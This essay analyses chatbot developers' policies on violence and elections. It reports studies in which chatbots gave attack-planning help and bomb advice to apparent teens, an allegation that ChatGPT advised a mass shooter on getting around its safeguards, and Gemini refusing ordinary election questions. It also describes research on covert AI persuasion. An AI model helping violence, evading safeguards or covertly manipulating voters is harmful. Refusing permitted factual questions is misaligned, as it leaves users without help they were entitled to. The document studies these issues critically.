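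OpenAI says it has stricter rules because it is committed to its models never facilitating terrorism or other acts of violence. There are also practical reasons not to borrow the Court's test. A court applies the test after the event, when it knows who spoke, to whom, and what the crowd did next. A model writes before anyone has published anything, when lawless action is hardly ever imminent, so a model that applied *Brandenburg* literally would write almost any call to violence. A wrongful refusal also leaves the user without a draft, which is less serious than the prison sentence a wrongful conviction can bring.

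The objection is that people now do much of their writing with chatbots, so a few companies can decide which rebellions they will help users defend. Governments also misuse the word "extremist". A Moscow court applied it to Meta in 2022, and the next year Russia's Supreme Court applied it to an "international LGBT movement" that does not exist as an organisation. A developer that relied on official lists would adopt such decisions.

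This objection is convincing for essays and speeches, which other people can answer. It is much weaker for the leaflet or the post about the police station, because society loses very little if the user has to write them alone. OpenAI could meet most of the objection by adding an example in which the model argues that a past or hypothetical uprising was justified.

### How chatbots respond to signs of an attack

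In November and December 2025, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys who seemed to be planning violence. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika in 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations of politicians and bombings of synagogues. The researchers hinted at the boys' intentions, such as through racist remarks or an interest in an earlier killer, and asked practical questions about places or weapons.

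Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the chatbots enabled violence about three-quarters of the time on average and discouraged it in 12 per cent of cases. ChatGPT helped in 61 per cent of cases. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in 100 per cent of cases and Meta AI in 97 per cent. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76 per cent of its responses.

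ChatGPT and Gemini each gave specific advice on making a bomb deadlier to a user who had asked about attacking synagogues. Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases. Copilot said it needed to be careful, then gave detailed advice about rifles.

Other help was information that anyone can find with a search engine. ChatGPT provided maps of a high school campus, and Meta AI listed gun shops and shooting ranges near a school. This help adds little harm, but the information's availability makes little difference under OpenAI's rule against helping users who reveal an illicit purpose. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that ChatGPT often broke its developer's rules, but much weaker evidence that chatbots make attacks easier.

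The companies responded in different ways:

- OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to detect and refuse violent requests better.
- Google said that the researchers had tested an older model which no longer powers Gemini.
- Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem. It added that it had contacted police around the world more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks.

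Gizmodo considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. With 18 scenarios, a gap of a few points between two chatbots means little, though the gap between Perplexity and Claude is far too wide to be chance. A bigger weakness is that the published percentages cover only users with violent intentions. Without results for the same questions from harmless users, such as a deer hunter or a parent visiting the school, readers can't tell whether Claude recognised the danger or refuses most questions about guns.

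Some attackers have used chatbots to prepare. In January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosives and how to evade the police. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warnings. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three girls at school in May 2025. He might well have attacked them anyway, but there were many chances to detect his plan during those months of conversation.

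OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards work more reliably in short conversations and may weaken in long ones, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI said it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several conversations. Testers have started to check longer conversations too. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI over many turns, against the harms listed in a Canadian bill on social media safety. It tested the apps separately from the versions that other businesses build on, which may have fewer filters.

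### The account behind the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before taking her own life, DW reports. About 25 people were injured, according to police figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

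OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. The system checks for several kinds of misuse, including using ChatGPT to further violent activities. OpenAI did not publish the messages that triggered the flag. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) mentions only unspecified uses that raised alarm about possible violent intentions.

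About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by Fortune (2026). Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). The Standard quotes an OpenAI statement that gives the threshold as a "credible or imminent" plan. Under that wording, a believable plan for an attack months away would have been enough.

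She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* quotes a Royal Canadian Mounted Police spokesman confirming that OpenAI contacted the force after the attack.

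OpenAI has since stopped requiring reviewers to see a target, a method and a date in the conversation before they refer a case, and experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the automated system's sensitivity.

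O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. She doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have alerted the police to this account in time, though nobody can know whether they would have prevented the attack.

Sam Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

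The family of a child critically wounded in the Tumbler Ridge shooting is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the shooter "information, guidance, and assistance" and acted as her confidant. In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a gun in a classroom and advised her on getting around its safeguards. The magazine did not describe its sources (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). A later media report alleges that the chatbot also gave her advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). Documents filed in the lawsuits contain details of the conversations (The Canadian Press, *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents*, 2026).

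No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the model failed before any reviewer had to decide whether to call the police, and better refusals might have mattered as much as that call.

### When a company should call the police

Refusing a request or banning an account does not stop someone who still intends to kill. A ban can make matters worse, because the company can no longer see what the user is doing and the user loses a chatbot that might have urged them to get help. OpenAI wants its model to keep talking to a man who is thinking of joining ISIS, yet its policy for violent users is to cut off their access.

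Therapists face a similar problem. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. At OpenAI, trained reviewers also read the conversation and judge the risk. Unlike therapists, they don't know the person and see only text. They must pick out the dangerous users from hundreds of millions of others, including people who write violent text because they are working on horror stories.

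Deciding which users to report to the police is very difficult because so few are planning an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 500 million users are planning one and give signs of it. If reviewers catch 45 of them and wrongly report one in every 100,000 other users, they report about 5,000 innocent people, and fewer than one report in 100 concerns a real attacker. If they wrongly report only one in a million, about one report in 12 does.

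A mistaken report can bring armed officers to the home of someone who is ill or merely angry. If users learn that dark thoughts may lead to a police visit, some will stop mentioning them, including to a chatbot that could have directed them to help. But a report isn't a conviction, and the police may already know that the person owns guns or has threatened a classmate, in which case a message that looks vague to OpenAI could be decisive. That is a good reason to report somewhat below the old threshold if experienced people review each case first, but it doesn't justify automatic reports.

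Under OpenAI's published procedure, the most serious flagged cases now go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. For users in distress, it may alert a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked, and in April it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. These measures are meant mainly for people who may harm themselves, but a parent who received an alert might also notice a planned attack.

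Anthropic promises in its policy to report child abuse material to the authorities, but makes no such promise in the section on violence. American law generally allows, but does not require, online services to disclose messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The EU's Digital Services Act requires services that store users' content to report suspected crimes that threaten life, but it is unclear whether that duty covers private conversations with a chatbot. Eby has called for a national threshold in Canada for when AI companies must report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a legal duty of care in place of voluntary commitments, citing claims that Character.AI encouraged teenagers towards violence against their families.

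With a common threshold, a dozen employees would at least not have to invent one for each case. The threshold would need to specify how likely and how imminent an attack must be. It would also need to protect companies that report in good faith, because otherwise their safest legal option would be to report everything to the police.

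## Election rules: deception, targeting and scale

A chatbot developer's election rules can restrict deception, targeting and scale. A false polling notice is deceptive, and a letter that exploits one neighbour's insecurities is targeted. Ten thousand campaign emails can break the rules solely because a machine produced so many, even if they contain nothing false or personal. OpenAI restricts all three. Anthropic once banned nearly all campaigning and now mainly restricts deception.

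### False dates, invented endorsements and cloned voices

Bans on lying about how to vote are the easiest to justify. Someone who arrives a day late because of a false election date can no longer vote, whereas a false claim about a candidate's tax plan can still be rebutted before people vote. American courts make a similar distinction. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may ban messages intended to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures, but federal appeals courts have struck down state laws against lying about candidates and ballot measures.

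Convictions are still hard to secure. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted fake adverts telling Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of conspiracy. An appeals court threw out the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he agreed the plan with anyone else.

Fabricated endorsements are harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI bans fake endorsements, testimonials, voter letters and comments, but press officers often draft a supporter's quotation and send it to the supporter for approval. If a user asks for two sentences in which the local fire chief backs Candidate X, the result is a forgery only if it is used without the chief's approval. A model could reasonably write the quotation and label it as a draft for the chief to approve, which would not hinder an honest press officer.

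Impersonation can mislead people who would ignore an anonymous message. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of people got a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording, which an acquaintance made with voice-cloning software. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. Anthropic now has two clauses that cover such a call. One bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, election authority, campaign or news outlet. The other bans mass automated calls or messages to voters that hide their artificial origin.

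Anthropic also forbids "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", including information about parties and policies. Read literally, this rule covers much ordinary campaigning. For example, a leaflet might say that a councillor "cut school funding" when she voted for a budget that rose more slowly than inflation. She and her opponents would disagree about whether the claim was misleading, and Claude could not settle the dispute. The rule is workable only if Anthropic limits it to clear fabrications.

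### Why ChatGPT draws election interference as a cartoon

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had begun changing the style of some election images instead of refusing to make them. If a user asks for a picture that shows election interference or may discourage voting, such as poll workers tipping ballots into a river, ChatGPT produces a cartoon-like illustration rather than a photorealistic image. OpenAI wants to reduce the risk that people mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary.

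This is a fairly good safe completion for pictures. A columnist writing about fraud claims still gets an illustration, but someone who wants to fake proof of fraud gets only a drawing, which won't convince anyone. A trainer who wants a realistic picture to teach poll workers what tampering looks like loses a little.

The method works only when realism deceives people. A drawing of a ballot box with the wrong date on it misleads people as well as a photograph would, and perhaps better, since real voting leaflets often use drawings. OpenAI therefore still needs its ban on demobilisation, and the model still needs to check any date it puts in a picture.

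OpenAI also marks the images it generates with SynthID, an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot, and with signed metadata under an industry standard called C2PA. It has previewed a public tool that checks an image for both. If the tool finds the watermark, the image almost certainly came from OpenAI's software. A negative result shows very little, because the image may have come from a different generator.

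### State laws on election deepfakes

By late 2025 about 28 American states had laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of candidates and sometimes of officials. Most require a label. Texas and Minnesota make it a crime to spread certain fakes in the run-up to an election.

California's laws on deceptive election content have fared badly in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody advert that used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her candidacy. After Elon Musk shared it, Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and he signed new restrictions in September. One law let people sue over materially deceptive election content distributed in the 120 days before a vote, and required a label even on parody. Another required large platforms to remove or label such content.

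Kohls sued, and in October 2024 Judge John Mendez suspended most of the first law. The label that law required would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In August 2025 Mendez struck down the first law under the First Amendment and held that Section 230 overrode the separate law on platforms.

In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's law, without deciding whether it was constitutional. The judge found that Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and that a state legislator who sued with him had waited too long. X brought its own case against the law that April.

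The California rulings suggest that a state law against lies about polling day is much more likely to survive in court than one against fake videos of politicians, because courts strongly protect parody and political argument. A modest labelling rule has a better chance of surviving than a ban. OpenAI supports a federal bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, that would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. If the bill passes, it will probably face the same First Amendment challenge.

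Most of the state laws apply to people who distribute a fake, so they usually don't cover the developer whose model made it. The developer's own rules matter more when someone asks a model to make a fake. Those rules apply all year and can prohibit a parody that the state could not ban.

### Candidate X, John next door and a father of two

OpenAI's rule on targeting is a root-level rule in the Model Spec. The October 2025 text bars the model from providing content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". Political content for a broad audience is acceptable, whichever side it favours. One of the red lines also rules out "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". Mowshowitz found that red line unchanged in October 2026, though the worked examples may have changed.

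A chatbot should write a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice if a user asks for one. The speech is partisan and meant to win votes, but its argument is the same for everyone, and a rival can hear it and respond.

If a user asks for a letter that plays on his neighbour John's insecurities to turn John against the mayor, the model should decline and offer a persuasive letter without the personal targeting. It should also refuse to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Britain by stressing their economic anxieties. It can instead offer posts about personal finance and the British economy for a general audience.

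In those two cases, the users want to exploit someone's worries. OpenAI also lists requests that don't mention any weakness, such as a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. It therefore seems to treat targeting a group as manipulation in itself, which is a much broader rule. Campaigners have long told pensioners about pensions and farmers about farm subsidies, and most people would call that answering voters' concerns. The rule is also easy to avoid, even innocently, because a user can ask for a leaflet about pensions for a general audience and deliver it only to retirement homes.

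In the hardest example, a man says that he is 41, has two young daughters and cares about how AI will shape the country. He is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI counts a flat refusal as a violation, but it also forbids a case against Candidate X tailored to the man's life. The model should say that it can't engage in tailored political persuasion, give him neutral information on AI policy and on matters of interest to parents, and then set out the general arguments for Candidate Y.

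The reason is that a canvasser can pose as the voter he wants to persuade. Suppose he wants to win over a 41-year-old father in the next street. He types the same message in the first person, as if he were that father, and the model writes a case fitted to the father's age, children and interests, which the canvasser then sends to him. An honest voter could type identical words, so the model can't give the tailored case to voters without also giving it to campaigners.

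OpenAI accepts the risk of this kind of deception in its shoplifting example, where a thief can pose as a shopkeeper. One plausible reason for the difference is that a shopkeeper who gets no shoplifting methods gets nothing useful, while the undecided father still gets the facts and arguments and can apply them to his own life.

But the canvasser can apply them too. The approved answer already picks out topics for a parent with young daughters, which is part of the targeting, and leaves the canvasser little to write. A campaigner can also write the targeted letter first and have the model translate it or correct the grammar, since OpenAI's exception for user-supplied text covers this category. The rule therefore closes the loophole for someone who wants 5,000 finished letters, but getting a single letter takes only a little more work.

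*SpecEval* found that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, complied with the company's specification 79 per cent of the time on average, but less often with its rule against political manipulation. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times.

### OpenAI's ban on campaigning at scale

OpenAI's usage policy restricts high-volume campaigning. According to the company's help page on campaigning, users may not use its services to create campaign messages at scale, automate outreach, decide which individuals should receive which message, run a public-facing campaign chatbot or connect campaign content to outside distribution tools. The ban applies to every user, not only official campaigns, and to true messages as well as false ones.

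Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for internal memos, research summaries, budgets, data analysis, event planning, cybersecurity and legal compliance. They may also use it to draft speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. But OpenAI prohibits mass mailings of individualised or segmented messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent".

The rule depends more on how a message is delivered than on how many people receive it. A candidate may read a ChatGPT-drafted speech to a million television viewers, but may not have ChatGPT turn it into emails for 5,000 supporters. This distinction makes more sense as a guard against automation than as a limit on reach. A candidate can give only so many speeches, while an automated system can write a different message for each voter and send them all without anyone deciding to.

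OpenAI justifies the limits as a way to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. It does not argue that mass campaigning is wrong, and political parties have sent bulk mail for decades. OpenAI gives no review date or test for ending the limits, though a rule meant to give people time to adapt should have one or the other.

The company also bars political adverts from its platform. It promises this only for "this cycle", so the policy could change before the next American election. Caution about such adverts is sensible because they would appear beside answers that many users treat as neutral advice, and a person's chats could reveal far more to an advertiser than their age and postcode. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising.

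### How Anthropic gave up its ban on campaigning

Anthropic began with a stricter rule than OpenAI's. Its 2023 policy listed political campaigning as a prohibited business use. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced a single set of standards for businesses and individuals, effective 6 June 2024. The section headed "Do Not Create Political Campaigns or Interfere in Elections" banned promoting a particular candidate, party, issue or position, and soliciting votes, money or public support for a political entity. It also banned lobbying, including direct communication with officials to influence policy.

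Taken literally, those clauses barred a resident from using Claude to write to the council in support of a new bus lane. They also barred the Candidate X speech that OpenAI's model is supposed to write. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) confirms that the company kept this ban through the November 2024 presidential election.

Anthropic narrowed its rules from 15 September 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company introduced the original ban because the risks of AI-generated political content were unknown, but that users had complained that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules would prohibit only uses that deceive, disrupt democratic processes or "involve voter and campaign targeting".

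The current text of Anthropic's policy is narrower still. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates it to 12 November 2026. The section on democratic processes bans concealed automation, impersonation, false information, disruption of elections, and the use of deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. Nothing in the policy bans honest campaigning or lobbying, and the restriction on voter targeting is also gone.

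Some general clauses still limit what a campaign can do with voters' data:

- Customers may not track people's online activities or associations without their consent.
- They may not use biometric data, such as facial features, to infer someone's political opinions.
- They may not combine personal data into profiles for sale or disclosure without the subjects' knowledge, but only where this serves a use that the policy already prohibits.
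- They may not build or run a product that uses manipulative techniques to impair people's decisions.

A party could therefore ask Claude for one truthful letter to pensioners and another to students without breaking any of these rules. Even the letter about John's insecurities doesn't clearly break them, since a single letter probably doesn't count as a product. Claude might well decline to write it, but based on its own judgement rather than the usage policy.

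| Campaign task | OpenAI | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A speech for the candidate to deliver | Allows it | Allows it |
| A truthful email to 5,000 supporters | Bans it | Allows it if the sponsor is clear |
| Different messages for different groups of voters | Bans them | Has no specific ban |
| Choosing which voters get which message | Bans it | Has no specific ban, but limits tracking and profiling |
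| A campaign chatbot that talks to voters | Bans it | Allows it if it discloses that it is an AI |
| An invented endorsement | Bans it | Bans it |
| A false polling date | Bans it | Bans it |

Anthropic's approach is easier to defend on principle because each clause describes something that wrongs a voter. OpenAI's is easier to enforce, since a monitoring system can count 5,000 emails but can't readily determine whether the claims in them are misleading. Anthropic also relies more on the assumption that truthful, personalised messages do little damage. Whether that is true depends on how much tailored persuasion changes votes.

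### Google's limits on election answers

Google went further and stopped its chatbot, Gemini, from answering many questions about elections. It announced the restriction in December 2023 and extended it during 2024 to India, the United States and other countries holding elections. Gemini sent users to Google Search instead, even when they asked simple factual questions about candidates. In March 2025, months after the American election, TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined some questions about elections and political figures that ChatGPT and Claude answered.

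These refusals protected users from Gemini's mistakes and Google from embarrassment, and had little to do with stopping manipulators. There was some reason for this caution early on. In February 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a group of journalists and researchers, asked election officials and other experts to rate five models' answers to questions about voting. The raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate.

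Developers can now have chatbots look up answers to voting questions. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT shows registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan group that compiles them with state and local officials. Claude displays a banner that links to the same group's voter guide. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92 per cent of test questions about the American midterms and Sonnet 4.6 for 95 per cent. For the rest, the models relied on their training, which may have been out of date. A sourced answer is better than a refusal for a voter who asks where to vote, but a refusal is better than a wrong answer given confidently.

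### Anthropic's test of 600 requests

In the same April 2026 announcement, Anthropic described a test of how well Claude follows its election policy. The company wrote 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material or civic education resources. A model passed by declining the harmful requests and helping with the legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time, or all but one of the 600 requests.

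Including the legitimate requests was a good decision. A model that refused every election request would score 50 per cent here, but it would score 100 per cent if the test contained only harmful requests.

The scores are weaker evidence of how a model handles difficult cases. A model that gets almost everything right was probably tested mostly on clear examples, and the hard requests are those like the fire chief's quotation, where the same words can be honest or fraudulent. Anthropic wrote the rules and the prompts and reported the results itself. Even for similar requests, zero failures in 300 harmful prompts is statistically consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1 per cent, which matters when millions of people use the product.

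Simulated users who worked step by step towards an influence operation over a longer conversation were much more likely to get help than those who asked outright. In these conversations, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 per cent. The tests did not include the extra monitoring that Anthropic applies to its live products.

The test also measures agreement with a policy that keeps changing. Anthropic counted requests for campaign content as legitimate in April 2026, but many of them would have violated its 2024 rules. Responses that scored 100 per cent in the newer test would have scored badly in one based on the 2024 rules. The result also can't show whether Claude is safer than ChatGPT, because OpenAI forbids some of the material that Claude was supposed to produce. No one measured whether refusals kept false claims from reaching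 voters.

### Do scale rules hurt small campaigns?

A Senate candidate can hire writers, a digital agency and a data team, while a town council candidate may have only two volunteers. If the council candidate wants to email 3,000 households about a planned road and answer the 200 people who write back, a chatbot could save days of work. OpenAI forbids much of this help. A well-funded campaign can pay people to do the same job, or pay an engineer to set up an open-weight model, so the rule may widen the gap between the two campaigns.

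The ban on political adverts could have a similar effect if chatbots become an important place to advertise. *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2021) compared candidates' adverts in the 2018 American elections and found that a much wider range of candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, particularly candidates for lower offices. Cheap online advertising seems to have let candidates advertise who could not afford television.

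A decent reply is that small campaigns spend much of their time on research, scheduling, budgets and compliance, and OpenAI allows help with all of it. Automation also helps more when a campaign has a large voter database and a large budget for sending messages, so lifting the ban might help the Senate candidate more than the council candidate, who has only one road to write about. A rich campaign could test thousands of versions of a message on millions of voters.

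That reply supports a ban on automated, individually tailored messaging better than it supports a ban on one truthful email to 3,000 households. OpenAI's wording doesn't clearly separate the two. It lists "campaign emails" as a prohibited use without setting a minimum number, but also permits "everyday writing". A volunteer who reads the page may give up on a harmless newsletter. Volunteers who send one without checking will probably never hear from OpenAI, because a single email is hard to notice amid the activity of hundreds of millions of users.

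A limit on the number of recipients would remove most of this unfairness. OpenAI could let anyone write a single untargeted message for up to, say, 10,000 people if the message names its sponsor, while keeping the ban on segmented messages and automatic replies. Large campaigns might split their mailings across accounts to stay under the limit, but OpenAI already looks for coordinated accounts when it investigates influence operations.

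## How far AI persuasion changes political views

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first election rules before anyone had good measurements of how far a chatbot can change political opinions. Researchers have since tested this on more than 100,000 people. A short chat with a chatbot usually changes paid volunteers' opinions more than a political advert would. Few voters have such chats in ordinary life, so the effect on elections is probably much smaller. The evidence supports some of the election rules better than others, and it supports the rule on targeting rather poorly.

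### Opinions before and after a chat

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain and appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models that argued for a set position, and then rated it again. Compared with people who had no persuasive chat, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's position in the average test, and nearly 12 points with the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

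Chatbots change people's views of famous candidates less than their views of policies. In a study that *Nature* published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points according to Waldron, but by 2.3 points according to a co-author of the study quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 people respectively, voters who opposed the model's candidate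 moved by about 10 points.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect lasted a month. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs with a chatbot. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier, but few had thought much about psychedelics. If that explains the larger shift, chatbots could matter more in referendums and local races than in presidential elections.

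Persuasion can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Chatting with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The models that changed opinions most were no better at getting signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. A campaign could therefore use a chatbot to get its own supporters to vote, and a study that measured only opinions would miss the effect. But signing a petition during a paid survey takes far less effort than voting, and the researchers did not test whether a chatbot can talk people out of voting.

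*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, but the models were 4.6 points more persuasive. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. A model limited to human length and speed only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The models seem to have been more persuasive because they supplied more information, which no campaign could match with human staff across thousands of conversations.

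Much of what OpenAI restricts is text that voters read but don't reply to. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues showed some participants a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. A chat with the same model was 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive, which implies that the message shifted views by about 7 points. That is still a large effect, but the researchers paid participants to read the message, whereas many voters delete campaign emails unopened. The evidence therefore supports OpenAI's ban on public-facing campaign chatbots more strongly than its ban on bulk email.

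Anthropic allows a campaign chatbot if it discloses that it is an AI. Participants in the *Nature* study knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), but they still changed their minds. Disclosure keeps a campaign honest about its use of AI, but it probably doesn't make the chatbot much less persuasive.

### From percentage points to votes

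A shift of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale measures how far support moved, not how many voters switched sides. A Trump supporter who moves from 20 to 24, on a scale where 100 means full support for Harris, still votes for Trump. David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 studies, said that about one American in 25 reported a different voting intention after the chat, as did about one in ten Canadians and Poles, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

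Estimating the effect on an election requires multiplying that figure by the share of voters who would have such a conversation. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8 per cent of American adults used chatbots for information about the 2026 election. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

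Suppose an election has a million voters, and 80,000 of them use chatbots for information about it. Suppose also that these chatbots all argue for Candidate X as hard as the models in the experiments did, and that half of the 80,000 already support her. If one in 25 of the other 40,000 switches from her rival to her, she gains 1,600 votes and her rival loses 1,600, so her margin improves by 3,200 votes, or 0.32 percentage points.

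| Assumptions, for one million voters | Voters who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| All 80,000 have a persuasive chat, and 1 opponent in 25 switches | 1,600 | 0.32 points |
| All 80,000 have one, and 1 opponent in 10 switches | 4,000 | 0.8 points |
| Only 8,000 have one, and 1 opponent in 25 switches | 160 | 0.03 points |

The first two rows are close to an upper bound on the effect for voters who go to a chatbot themselves, because most of them want facts and ordinary chatbots do not campaign for anyone. If rival campaigns both used persuasive chatbots, much of the effect would cancel out. The effect also fades, so a chat a month before polling day might have only a third as much influence on the vote.

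But the sum is a guess, because the share of voters could be much higher. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15 per cent of 1,892 registered voters polled in May 2026 planned to ask chatbots for political information. A campaign could also text its own chatbot to voters who never asked for one. Even the smallest figure in the table would have been enough to change the result of the 2000 presidential election, which was decided by 537 of nearly six million votes in Florida.

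### Eight weeks of covert persuasion in 2026

During the American midterm campaign, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in the field, as they report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it, and after four weeks randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive chat about the policy at the end.

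Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open chat moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated one survey question as an imaginary referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The open chat changed the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign changed it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

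The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions about the economy to create openings. The views of people who did get the message moved only a little more, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users still rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it.

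The tenfold gap probably overstates somewhat how much more persuasive the open chat was than the covert arguments. Participants answered the survey minutes after the open chat, but some had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert argument in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. That comparison is not properly random, because it depends on what people chose to discuss, but some of the gap seems to come from the effect of covert arguments fading over time.

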